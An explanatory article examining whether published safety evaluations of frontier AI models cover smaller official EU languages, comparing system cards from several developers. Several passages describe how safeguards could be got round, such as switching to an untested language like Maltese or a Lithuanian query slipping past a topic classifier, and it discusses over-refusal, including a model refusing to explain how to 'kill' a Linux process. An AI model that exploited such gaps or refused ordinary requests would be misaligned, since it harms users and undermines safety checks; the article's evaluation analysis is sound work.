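# Do safety evaluations of frontier AI models cover the smaller official EU languages?

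## The official EU languages and what it means to test a model in one

The European Union has 24 official languages. EU citizens can write to its institutions in any of them, and the institutions must reply in the same language, according to the EU's languages page. Many EU citizens now also write to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Companies that build the most capable of these test, among other things, whether the models help with harmful requests, and publish some of the results. The question here is whether those tests cover smaller official languages such as Slovenian, Maltese and Estonian.

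### Twenty-four languages, six of them small

*Multilingualism* (Katsarova, 2022) notes that all 24 language versions of an EU law have the same legal value, and no law can enter into force until the EU has translated it into every official language.

The official EU languages differ widely in their number of speakers. For the European Commission's survey *Europeans and their languages* (2024), interviewers asked 26,523 people aged 15 and over, across all 27 member states, for their mother tongue. The table gives the results in whole percentages.

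| Share of EU respondents with this mother tongue | Official languages |
|---|---|
| 19% | German |
| 14% | French |
| 13% | Italian |
| 9% | Spanish |
| 8% | Polish |
| 5% | Dutch |
| 4% | Romanian |
| 3% | Greek, Hungarian, Portuguese |
| 2% | Bulgarian, Czech, English, Swedish |
| 1% | Croatian, Danish, Finnish, Lithuanian, Slovak, Slovenian |
| No EU-wide figure | Estonian, Irish, Latvian, Maltese |

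The last four have no figure, presumably because they round to zero. Within the 1% row, Croatian, Danish, Finnish and Slovak each have around five million native speakers or more, while Lithuanian and Slovenian each have between two and three million. That gap is a reasonable cutoff, so "smaller official languages" here means the six below it: Maltese, Irish, Estonian, Latvian, Slovenian and Lithuanian. Irish became an official EU language in 2007 and the other five in 2004.

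National censuses show how small some of these languages are. Statistics Estonia's *Demographic and ethno-cultural characteristics of the population*, from the 2021 census, reports that 67% of residents, or roughly 870,000 people, are native speakers of Estonian. Another 223,950 speak it as a foreign language. Maltese has at most 519,562 speakers in Malta, since that was the country's total population in NSO Malta's *Census of Population and Housing 2021*. The language is also becoming somewhat less common among children. A later volume of the same census reports that nearly a quarter of Maltese nationals under ten had English as their primary language.

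Irish is hard to classify by size because the number of speakers depends almost entirely on who counts as one. In the 2022 census, 1,873,997 people said they could speak Irish, according to *Irish Language and the Gaeltacht* by the CSO, Ireland's statistics office. That is more than the number who can speak Estonian in Estonia. But over half of these Irish speakers said they did not speak it well, and only 71,968 spoke it daily outside school. The Commission's survey found that 4% of respondents in Ireland were native Irish speakers, while the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Population of EU most-least spoken official languages as mother tongues* (2018) gives roughly 2.5%. Either figure means fewer than 200,000 native speakers.

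The number of speakers does not determine whether a language is official, either. Catalan is not an official EU language, although it is the mother tongue of slightly under 1% of people in the EU, a much larger share than Estonian or Maltese, which are official.

### Few speakers and little text

Language models learn from text, so the number of people who speak a language matters less than how much text in it developers can collect. Researchers call a language low-resource when little text is available for training. They usually grade languages with a taxonomy such as the one Joshi and colleagues published in 2020, which is based on the amount of data for each language. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites this taxonomy.

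Languages with few speakers often have little text. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2018) complained that the smaller languages had the least data, the fewest specialists and the least money, though they stood to gain most from language technology. Its *LT coverage of European languages* (2020) compared 31 languages and found that four, all state languages, had weak or no technological support.

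But the number of speakers is only a loose guide to how much text and technology a language has. In 2012 Basque, with under a million speakers, already had better language technology than Lithuanian, with two to three million. EU membership also produces text. Because every EU law has to exist in every official language, Maltese has a large stock of legal prose with counterparts in 23 other languages, far more than its half a million speakers would otherwise have had reason to write. Irish got less of this text for a long time because the EU was short of Irish translators and, until the end of 2021, an exemption limited how many documents it had to translate. Legal text is also of limited use for safety purposes, since a corpus of regulations on fisheries and food labelling probably contains very little slang, abuse or teenage distress.

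"Low-resource" is also a very broad label. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review centred on African languages, criticises earlier surveys for grouping those languages into a generic low-resource category. The same objection applies to European languages. A finding about Zulu or Swahili is only weak evidence about Latvian, because the languages differ in the amount and kind of text they have.

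Models used to answer poorly in languages with little text, but this has changed quickly. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports Claude models' results on Global-MMLU, a set of exam-style knowledge questions in many languages. In Yoruba, a West African language with far less text online than English, the strongest model in the table, Claude Fable 5.2, reaches 98.5% of its own English score, and the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. The table's 15 languages include none of the six smaller official languages, so we can only guess how the models would score in those. It would be surprising, though, if the best models were much worse in Estonian than in Yoruba.

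Fluency in a language makes a model more useful for harmful purposes as well as legitimate ones. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that models of that time tended to follow instructions less well in low-resource languages, and so gave less relevant answers. A model that can barely write Maltese is not much help to a Maltese-speaking fraudster. As models improve, that accidental protection disappears, leaving only what the model has learned about when to decline a request.

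### A chatbot that answers in Estonian

Estonia's AI Leap programme, which began in 2025, has already put an Estonian-language chatbot built on a leading American model into schools. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study on a website for public servants, says OpenAI built the app with researchers at the University of Tartu. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that it runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for education. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and asks students about their task before helping, whereas ordinary ChatGPT would write the essay for them.

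The pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. Students got access in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. In May the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said about half of the 20,000 students were using it (Fintech Baltics News, 2026). A notice of 13 November 2026 from Eurydice, the EU's education information network, describes the programme's expansion across general and vocational education in the current school year.

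Thousands of teenagers are talking to a frontier model in Estonian, which has under a million native speakers, and some will ask it about things other than homework. The developers seem to have considered this, since the app can recognise warning signs in a conversation and steer a student towards Estonian support services. They also test it continuously against 19 criteria drawn up by Estonian educational psychologists, but these concern tutoring, such as whether the app helps a student plan or prompts them to find their own mistakes. The case study gives no figures for how often the app refuses harmful requests in Estonian or how often it refuses reasonable ones.

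A test in standard Estonian could also miss how some students in Estonian schools write. About 29% of Estonia's residents have Russian as their mother tongue, and a student from a Russian-speaking home may well write to the app in a mixture of the two languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* quotes a finding by Banerjee and colleagues, on languages of the Global South, that safeguards "weaken sharply" on mixed-language input as well as on low-resource languages. The finding may not hold for Estonian mixed with Russian, and a test in standard Estonian would not show whether it does.

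### Three behaviours, and how testers score them

The first behaviour is refusal. If someone asks in Latvian for a text message that poses as a bank and gets pensioners to send their PIN codes, the model should decline, though it might explain how such scams work so that people can spot them. Some developers now train models to answer this way. The paper *Who Pays More for Safety* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues on moving from "hard refusals" to "safe-completions", answers that are as useful as possible without helping with the harm. To measure refusal, testers give the model a set of harmful requests and count how often it declines or redirects. The harmless response rate is the share of responses that do not help with the harm.

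Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, in which the model refuses a legitimate request that touches on a sensitive subject. For example, a Lithuanian father might ask which common medicines are most poisonous to a toddler so that he can lock them away, and the model declines as if he were asking how to poison a child. Testing for over-refusal requires a separate set of requests, all of which the model should answer.

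Neither score means much without the other, because a model that refused every message in Maltese would have a perfect harmless response rate but be useless to anyone writing in Maltese. This is especially a concern in small languages, where a model may interpret sentences less reliably. It could then err towards caution or towards compliance, and testing is needed to find out which.

The third behaviour is producing harmful content in response to a harmless request. For example, a user might ask in Slovenian for a funny wedding toast and get one that mocks the Roma families in the next village. Neither a refusal test nor an over-refusal test would catch this. The tester has to give the model ordinary prompts, read its responses, and know enough about the place to recognise an insult.

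Each of these tests needs requests in the language being tested, which testers either translate from English or have native speakers write, and a grader who can read the answers. The grader is very often another language model, known as an LLM judge, and how well it knows the language affects the score. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* argues that existing multilingual benchmarks check only whether a model refuses, so they miss a model that goes along with a user's dangerous assumption when the user has not asked for anything forbidden. It adds that when a model writes a language badly, the score can confuse unsafe answers with ungrammatical ones. An irrelevant or garbled reply to the request for a bank scam is harmless, but it should not count as good judgement by the model.

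### System cards and the five grades of coverage

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's own tests comes from its system cards. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the tests it ran and what they showed. The developer chooses which languages to test and how finely to break down the results.

These choices make "tested in Slovenian" a vaguer phrase than it looks. It helps to sort the published evidence for a language into five grades, from the most informative to the least:

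1. The developer gives a separate safety result for the language.
2. The developer names the language among those it tested for safety, but pools the result with others into a single average.
3. The developer reports safety tests in "multiple languages" without naming them.
4. The language appears only in tests of knowledge or skill, such as exam questions or translation.
5. The language does not appear.

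Pooled scores deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because an average over many languages can hide a poor result in one. Suppose a model gives harmless responses to 99% of harmful requests in nine languages and to 80% in Slovenian. With equal numbers of requests in each language, the average is 97.1%, which looks fine even though the model fails twenty times as often in Slovenian as in any of the others. The pooled score is still somewhat useful, since it shows that someone ran the test in Slovenian and it limits how bad the Slovenian result can be. However, that limit is loose with ten languages and almost disappears with fifty.

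Tests of knowledge rank below even safety tests in unnamed "multiple languages" because they measure what a model knows, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A model that passes a chemistry exam in Lithuanian may or may not refuse to explain in Lithuanian how to make a poison. If anything, passing the exam suggests that the model could explain it accurately.

The bottom grade is the easiest to misread, because a language that receives it may still have been tested. Developers run tests they do not publish, and customers run their own. Anthropic's page on multilingual support advises customers to test whichever languages they need. The makers of the Estonian school app test it all the time, but there is no particular reason to expect the underlying model's system card to include those tests. Someone outside the company cannot distinguish a language that nobody tested from one that the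 developer tested and left out of the card, and the omission does not show how well the model behaves in either.

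## Anthropic's system cards: seven named languages, two of them official in the EU

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, names the languages used in its main safety test, so outsiders can at least place those languages on the five-grade scale. The details here come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is less restricted in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted.

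### One message, one answer, seven languages

The main test consists of single requests. Anthropic gives the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas, such as illegal substances and targeted violence, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and reports the harmless response rate. It also gives the model legitimate requests in the same areas and languages, and reports the over-refusal rate.

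Anthropic runs both sets in two configurations. One uses the API, through which other companies build Claude into their products, and gives the model no further instructions. The other uses claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that includes some on safety.

| Fable 5.1, all seven languages together | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
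| Over-refusal rate | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |

The model gave some help with about one in 19 harmful requests through the API and about one in 210 on claude.ai. Real users should get less help than either figure suggests, because Anthropic left out some of the safeguards it applies in production, such as real-time monitoring, and it grades strictly. In one example, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders flagged many such answers, including ones that discouraged drug use.

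The difference between the two columns matters for small languages because a company building an app for Latvian or Maltese speakers would start from the API and have to write its own safety instructions. Anthropic's instructions work well across the seven languages as a whole. They are presumably in English, and it would be useful to know whether they work as well when the rest of the conversation is in Latvian.

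Only two of the seven languages, English and French, are official in the EU. In the European Commission's survey, 16% of respondents had one of these two as their mother tongue, while 19% had German, which the test omits along with Italian, Spanish and Polish. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the EU's Code of Practice, but it does not appear to have chosen the languages with the EU in mind. Since the test leaves out 22 of the 24 official languages, the absence of Estonian does not show neglect of small languages in particular.

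There is a decent case for testing these seven languages. They use six scripts and come from several language families, and a company with customers all over the world has good reason to test Arabic and Hindi before Slovenian. If a model refuses reliably in languages as different as Korean and Arabic, that is some reason to expect it to refuse in Slovenian, but not a very strong one. All seven languages have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text, so the test doesn't cover a language in which text is scarce.

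The coverage is a little odd for Estonia, since the test includes Russian, the mother tongue of a large minority there, but not Estonian, the official language and the mother tongue of most other residents.

### How much one average can hide

Anthropic gives one combined score for the seven languages, so French and English get the second of the five grades and no language gets the first.

An invented example shows how this can affect a comparison between two releases. Suppose a model gives harmless responses to 97% of harmful requests in each of seven languages. Its successor still manages 97% in six of them but only 80% in the seventh. With equal numbers of requests in each language, the average falls to 94.6%. The new model fails nearly seven times as often in the seventh language and no more often in the others, but a reader who sees only the 2.4-point drop in the average will probably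 conclude that it is slightly more permissive in every language.

The real figures are close to these. On the API, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.09% and its successor 94.67%. Anthropic does not attribute the decline to any language. It compares the new model with Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%, and traces most of that gap to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The explanation is credible, and Anthropic could only find it by breaking the score down by subject. But it does not rule out a difference between languages. Lapses on drug questions could be much more common in Hindi than in English, and the explanation would still be correct. Anthropic presumably knows whether they are, since it must know which language each request was in.

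Readers can use the card's averages to work out the highest possible failure rate for any one language. If every failure happened in one language, its rate would be seven times the average. The claude.ai average is 0.47%, so no language could be failing more than about 3.3% of the time, which is fairly reassuring for French speakers. The same calculation gives 37% for the API, which is too high a limit to be useful, although the true French rate is almost certainly far lower. The average for over-refusal on the API is 0%, so the rate must be 0% in every language.

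These limits assume equal numbers of requests in each language, but Anthropic does not give the number for each. If only 5% of the requests were in French, the failure rate for French requests on claude.ai could be as high as 9.4%.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to Maltese or Estonian, which are not included in the average. The margins of error don't cover them either, since the ± 0.73 on the API score accounts for chance in the sample of requests and answers, not for how far an untested language might differ from the tested ones. Publishing the seven results separately would be an easy improvement and would help French speakers, but Estonian speakers would learn from it only indirectly. For instance, if Hindi or Korean scored well below English, that would be a reason to worry about languages with less text.

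### Tests with no stated language

Anthropic runs many other safety tests, and for most of them it does not state a language.

| Test in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | Languages stated |
|---|---|
| Single requests, harmful and benign, in 16 policy areas | The seven |
| Single requests on child safety, self-harm and disordered eating | "All tested languages" |
| Longer conversations, including on child safety and self-harm | None |
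| Elections: 300 harmful and 300 benign requests | None |
| Political even-handedness: 1,350 pairs of prompts | None |
| Misuse of the coding agent Claude Code: 61 malicious prompts and 61 legitimate ones | None |

"All tested languages" presumably means the same seven. The tests without a stated language may be in English only, or they may include others.

The most important gap is in longer conversations, because the model does worst in them. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.30% of the time on the API. In conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% (±14 points), which the system prompt on claude.ai raised to 94%. On child safety, it scored 99.90% for single requests on the API and 84% for conversations. Some drop is natural, because the two kinds of score measure different things and a conversation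 offers more chances to go wrong. But a person in distress may well write more than one message, and the conversation score is more relevant when they do.

To build these conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's persona, objectives and tactics. Another Claude model then plays that user and tries to steer the conversation towards something harmful. In principle, the experts could easily adapt this to Estonian by telling the simulated user to write in Estonian. It would be harder to check the results, because someone would have to judge whether the simulated user sounds like an Estonian or like a translation. The experts also read the transcripts, so they would need to know Estonian or trust a translation.

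Sample size is also a problem. A margin of 14 points suggests only a few dozen conversations. Dividing the same number among seven languages would widen the margin for each to about 37 points, which would make the separate scores of very little use. Anthropic would have to run several times as many conversations to publish useful results by language, though the added cost should be modest when a model plays the user.

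Sometimes the right answer also depends on the user's country. Anthropic's system prompt directs the model to refer users with signs of an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation, but a user in Ljubljana needs a Slovenian service. A tester who translated the request into Slovenian and checked only that the answer was harmless would give full marks to an answer that referred the user to a helpline in the wrong country.

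Language is even more relevant to the tests on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to shift public opinion. Anthropic wrote sixteen scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. In some scenarios the simulated user wants help adapting a government's propaganda for new audiences, and in others the user wants a network of fictitious citizens to post on live platforms. The Baltic states are plausible targets for such campaigns, and a campaign aimed at Latvians would need posts in convincing Latvian. Anthropic does not state which audiences or languages the scenarios involve.

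In the election test, the model had a harmless response rate of 99.67% on the API and 100% on claude.ai, and it refused none of the benign requests. Anthropic based the requests on patterns in real use. This makes the test more realistic for most people, but it probably also means the test covers small languages less well, since requests about a Maltese election will be rare among Claude users' requests.

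Testers ran each prompt ten times in Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes and runs software by itself, and the model refused 90.3% of the malicious prompts. Programmers often write to such tools in English whatever their native language, so the missing languages may matter less here, but a user could still ask for malware in Lithuanian.

### Earlier and later cards

Anthropic used the seven-language test before Fable 5.1. In the same tables, it gives scores for Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, all between 96.34% and 97.09% on the API, and it says the method is largely similar to the one in the Opus 5 card. In that card's summary, Anthropic likewise says in general terms that harmless response rates were high and over-refusal was among the lowest of any recent model.

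Scores are harder to compare over a longer period because Anthropic changes its test requests from time to time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, introduced more difficult safeguard tests. Anthropic's earlier *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. The Opus 4.1 rate is higher than any API score in the September 2026 card, but because the tests changed, this does not mean that Claude has become less safe. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic also compared refusals with and without "extended thinking", in which the model reasons for longer before answering. The same kind of table, with a few more columns, could show results by language.

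Anthropic has released several models since 1 September. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate for single requests than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances, so the explanation is again a subject rather than a language. Sonnet 5.5 came out on 28 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) promised the smaller Haiku 5.5 within weeks. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their card still has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026). Because Anthropic revises its tests between releases, the seven languages are best read as its practice in September 2026,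 not as a fixed policy.

### Forty-two languages for exam questions

Anthropic covers many more languages when it tests what the model knows. On Global MMLU, the set of exam-style questions, Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across 42 languages. It averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Of those ten Indian languages, only Hindi is in the safety test, which omits Bengali and Tamil just as it omits German and Polish.

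The 94.0% does not show that the model refuses harmful requests in those 42 languages. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, without any safeguards, for some of its tests. Such a version would probably score about as well on Global MMLU as the public one, but it would refuse few of the harmful requests.

The scores of four Claude models point the same way.

| Model | Global MMLU, 42 languages | Harmless response rate on the API, 7 languages |
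|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.0% | 94.67% |
| Fable 5 | 93.6% | 96.94% |
| Opus 5 | 92.5% | 96.34% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89.0% | 96.67% |

Of the four models, Fable 5.1 scored highest on the exam questions but gave harmful help most often. Sonnet 5 had the lowest exam score, yet it gave harmful help less often than Fable 5.1. These results don't suggest that models with more knowledge refuse harmful requests more reliably, though four models from one company are too few to establish a pattern, and the two tests cover different languages.

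A knowledge score does help with safety evaluation in one way, by indicating whether a model understands a language well enough for a refusal test to be meaningful. Because the average score is 94.0%, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main problem in most of the 42 languages, though a few could score well below the average.

Anthropic mentions French, German, Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa as examples of the 42 languages. The public version of Global MMLU, which Cohere's research lab released in 2024, also has 42 languages, including Lithuanian but not Estonian, Irish, Latvian, Maltese or Slovenian. If Anthropic used the same list, Lithuanian gets the fourth of the five grades in this card, the same as German, and the other five smaller official languages get the lowest.

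## Cards from OpenAI, Google and other developers

OpenAI supplies the model behind the Estonian school app, so its system cards are a natural place to look for safety tests in a smaller official language. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes dozens of tests of what was then OpenAI's most capable public model. The running text doesn't name any human language in which OpenAI tested the model, not even English. It does name programming languages, listing C, C++, Go and Rust for a test of taking apart compiled software.

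### Hard cases from real use

OpenAI's main harmful-request test, the Production Benchmarks, is a set of conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use of its products. Earlier models had nearly reached the maximum score on OpenAI's older tests, so the company built this one around cases that its models were still handling badly. The score is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI described a narrower measure in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, which checked only the model's output.

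People use ChatGPT in many languages, so the Production Benchmarks may well contain some Estonian or Slovenian. This is not very reassuring, for two reasons.

A benchmark that reflects actual usage may contain too few conversations in a smaller language to affect the overall score. If one in 2,000 ChatGPT conversations were in Estonian, a benchmark of 10,000 conversations with the same mix of languages would contain five in Estonian. If the model failed all five instead of passing them, its overall score would fall by 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

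The other is how OpenAI chooses the cases. Building a test from poor responses requires someone or something to recognise that a response was poor. If OpenAI's graders read Estonian well, the method should favour small languages, because a language in which the model often fails would supply more than its share of hard cases. But if the graders miss failures in Estonian, those failures never reach the benchmark, and the model looks better than it is. The card doesn't give enough information to tell which is closer to the truth.

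OpenAI already uses a method that would help with the first problem. For cybersecurity, it reports macro-averages, which give each source of test conversations equal weight however many conversations it contains. The same could be done with languages. Imagine a test with 990 requests in English, where the model responds safely 99% of the time, and ten in Maltese, where it manages 60%. The ordinary average is 98.6%. The macro-average is 79.5%, which would make anyone ask what had gone wrong. (Ten requests are too few for a reliable Maltese score, so OpenAI would also need more of them.)

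### Over-refusal in the same card

For over-refusal in general, OpenAI plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. It concludes that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both, and is less likely to add needless or judgemental caveats. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the card, repeats the claim, again without mentioning language.

The picture in biology is more mixed, and here OpenAI gives figures.

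| Biology requests, model without external safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to the most severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe responses to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The new model, Astra, is much safer on harmful requests, but it also refuses twice as many benign ones (2.2% against 1.1%). SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found a similar trade-off when it tested Astra with safeguards. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

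The trade-off may well differ between languages, and OpenAI would need both scores for Slovenian to show how it falls there.

OpenAI notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores against attacks may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna is the cheapest GPT-6 model in the card, so a small company building an app for Maltese speakers has an obvious reason to choose it, but would have to check for itself whether the model is overcautious in Maltese.

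### Teenagers and indirect signs of danger

Some of OpenAI's tests depend on language more than others. A request for bomb-making instructions is fairly easy to recognise in any language the model understands, but it is harder to notice that someone is thinking about suicide when they haven't said so.

OpenAI tests this with conversations on self-harm and violence in which no single message usually reveals what the user intends. The model has to infer the intent from ambiguous signs across the whole conversation and respond in a way that calms the situation. Astra made significant gains on all of these test sets. But the signs often depend on idiom, such as a half-serious joke or local slang for cutting oneself. A model could know the standard Estonian word for self-harm but miss the word a 16-year-old in Narva would use.

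The card also has separate tests for users under 18, a group that includes many of the pupils using the Estonian app. OpenAI trains the model to apply stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders, emotional reliance and dangerous challenges when a user is known or predicted to be a minor. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. As with the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI drew on some of its hardest real cases and doesn't state their languages in the text.

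A head teacher in Estonia who read the whole card would learn only that the model has improved with teenagers in general.

### Attacks, and the filters around the model

OpenAI separately tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. It used other AI models to generate the attacks. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacking model that had not been used to produce Astra's training data, to check that Astra had learned to resist attacks in general and not only the ones it was trained on.

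Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks in the high-risk biology set, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were designed to defeat earlier models, so the comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, but 97.3% is still a strong result.

A developer could apply the same design to languages by leaving Latvian out of its safety training and then testing how much of the model's resistance carries over to Latvian. OpenAI's published results show that resistance carries over to a new attacker, but not whether it carries over to a new language, although an attacking model could easily have tried switching languages.

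OpenAI runs most of these tests on the model by itself, but the public version also has filters around it. In the main filter, a fast classifier scans each conversation for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it finds any, a slower model checks whether the response is dangerous enough to block. This saves computing power, but if the classifier doesn't recognise a Lithuanian conversation about growing a toxin as biology, the slower model never checks the response.

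Some of OpenAI's classifiers look for patterns in the model's internal activity, not just in the words. These may work better across languages, since a model's activity could be much the same when it discusses a toxin in Lithuanian as in English, but OpenAI would have to test this. The company describes the test cases for its filters as a mixture of real, synthetic and investigated conversations checked by experts, but gives no breakdown by language.

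### The languages OpenAI does name

OpenAI does name languages in some of its other reports, for tests of knowledge. Its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify content according to a policy the user supplies, has results in 14 languages on MMMLU. MMMLU consists of exam questions professionally translated from English. The 14 languages include French, German, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese and Latin American Spanish, but none of the six smaller official languages.

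An exam is an odd test for a moderation model like gpt-oss-safeguard. A moderator in Vienna would want to know how many German threats it misses and how many harmless messages it flags. The five official languages get the fourth of the five grades in that report, and the smaller ones get the fifth.

### Five publications in eleven weeks

OpenAI added two smaller models to the Astra card on 22 September. It published an update on those two models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. The model safety headings in both October documents are largely the ones from September, such as challenging prompts, users under 18 and images, and none of them concerns language.

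OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI found the new models less resistant to jailbreaks and then changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

Changes like this make it harder to test models in every official language. A company that tested GPT-6 Astra in Slovenian in September would have had to repeat the work in November, because a new refusal boundary can change both the harmless response rate and over-refusal. Automated tests make this affordable, but tests that need a Slovenian speaker to read every answer would be hard to repeat for a new model every few weeks. A sensible compromise might be to run the automated test for each release and bring in native speakers once or twice a year.

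### Google's "Multilingual Safety" row

Unlike OpenAI, Google says that it tests safety in several languages. Its recent Gemini model cards have a short table of automated safety tests, with a row called "Multilingual Safety". Google doesn't name the languages, and it gives the result only as a change from an earlier model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, the change was +0.11%.

That number is hard to use without the earlier model's score. If it means 0.11 percentage points, the rate at which the model breaks Google's policies could have risen from 0.20% to 0.31%, or from 20.00% to 20.11%. The table would show the same row in both cases, although the first model would be very safe and the second alarming. Adding up the changes from several cards doesn't help, because the total only shows how far the newest model is from the oldest, whose own score is missing.

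An average change can also hide large movements in opposite directions. Suppose that the test covers ten languages equally. The model's failure rate falls by 0.5 points in nine of them and rises by 5.6 points in the tenth. The average change is then +0.11 points:

(9 × −0.5 + 5.6) ÷ 10 = 0.11

A model could become noticeably worse in one language out of ten while the average reported in the card barely changed. There is no evidence that this happened with Gemini, and the most likely explanation for a small average change is that most languages changed little. But the published figure doesn't rule out a large decline in one of them.

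The row does show that Google runs a safety test in more than one language, and a sudden jump of several points would warn readers of a problem. A small change could mildly reassure a customer who had already tested the previous Gemini model in Latvian, if Latvian was among the languages, but a customer without earlier test results would learn very little from it.

Google reports over-refusal in a separate row, "unjustified refusals", which measures how well the model answers borderline requests it should not refuse. However, Google presents only the safety row as multilingual. If the model became safer in Slovenian by refusing half of all sensitive questions, the safety row would show an improvement, and the refusal row might not include Slovenian.

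Google could fix most of this by adding a list of languages and the actual rates. It must already have both, because it can't calculate the change without them. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so the figures here describe its practice with the previous generation.

### Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and DeepSeek

Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* charts, for each of eight languages, how often Llama 3 gave a harmful answer and how often it wrongly refused. Six are official EU languages (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish), and the other two are Hindi and Thai. The September 2026 cards from Anthropic and OpenAI do not give both rates for German.

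Meta was also unusually direct about the languages it had not covered. In the Llama 3.1 model card, it warned that the model could produce text in other languages without meeting Meta's standards for safety and helpfulness, and it strongly discouraged developers from using the model in those languages unless they added their own training and controls. This is much more useful to a company making a chatbot in Irish than no warning, but it leaves the safety work to that company, which may have five employees and no safety team. Meta has released several newer models since then, so its 2024 practice may not reflect what it does now, but it shows that a large developer can publish such results.

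Mistral, which is based in Paris, advertises its models' abilities in many languages. When it released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, it published separate exam scores for several of them, including French, German, Spanish and Italian, but no refusal rates. Mistral did report a small refusal test in its 2023 paper on its first model, Mistral 7B. With a safety instruction added, the model declined all 175 harmful prompts. The paper also includes an example of over-refusal, in which a Llama 2 model declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a program, while Mistral's model answered properly. Both tests were presumably in English.

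Mistral also sells a filter that other companies can use to detect harmful messages. When the service launched in November 2024, Mistral said it had trained the filter particularly on 11 languages. Six are official EU languages, the same six as in Meta's tests, and the other five are Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian. The list leaves out Polish and Dutch, as well as all the smaller official languages. This makes commercial sense because Mistral has customers all over the world, but it suggests that being based in the EU doesn't by itself lead a developer to cover the EU's languages.

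Microsoft's card for Phi-4-mini, a small open model from early 2025, reports that safety training had a positive effect on refusals across "multiple languages" but gives no result for any of them. Even so, Microsoft rightly went on to call for the industry to invest in safety tests that cover more languages, including low-resource ones, and take account of local culture.

The widest test among these developers comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In supplementary material to its 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek says it translated a set of safety questions into 50 languages, using the full set for widely used languages and only a sample for rarer ones. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it makes the results least certain for the languages with the least text. Because the questions were translated, they would also not test whether the model understands a threat or an insult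 that exists only in the target language.

### Would a list of languages help attackers?

A respectable argument for keeping system cards brief about languages is that the details could help people misuse the models. If OpenAI published a list of the languages it had tested and Maltese was missing, someone who wanted help with a weapon would know to try Maltese. Scores for every language would help them even more, because they could go straight to the language with the lowest score.

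OpenAI uses this kind of reasoning in another context. It describes the safeguards part of its card as a public summary of an internal report, from which it left out details that might be useful to attackers. It doesn't give this as its reason for leaving out languages, and may have left them out simply because nobody asked for them.

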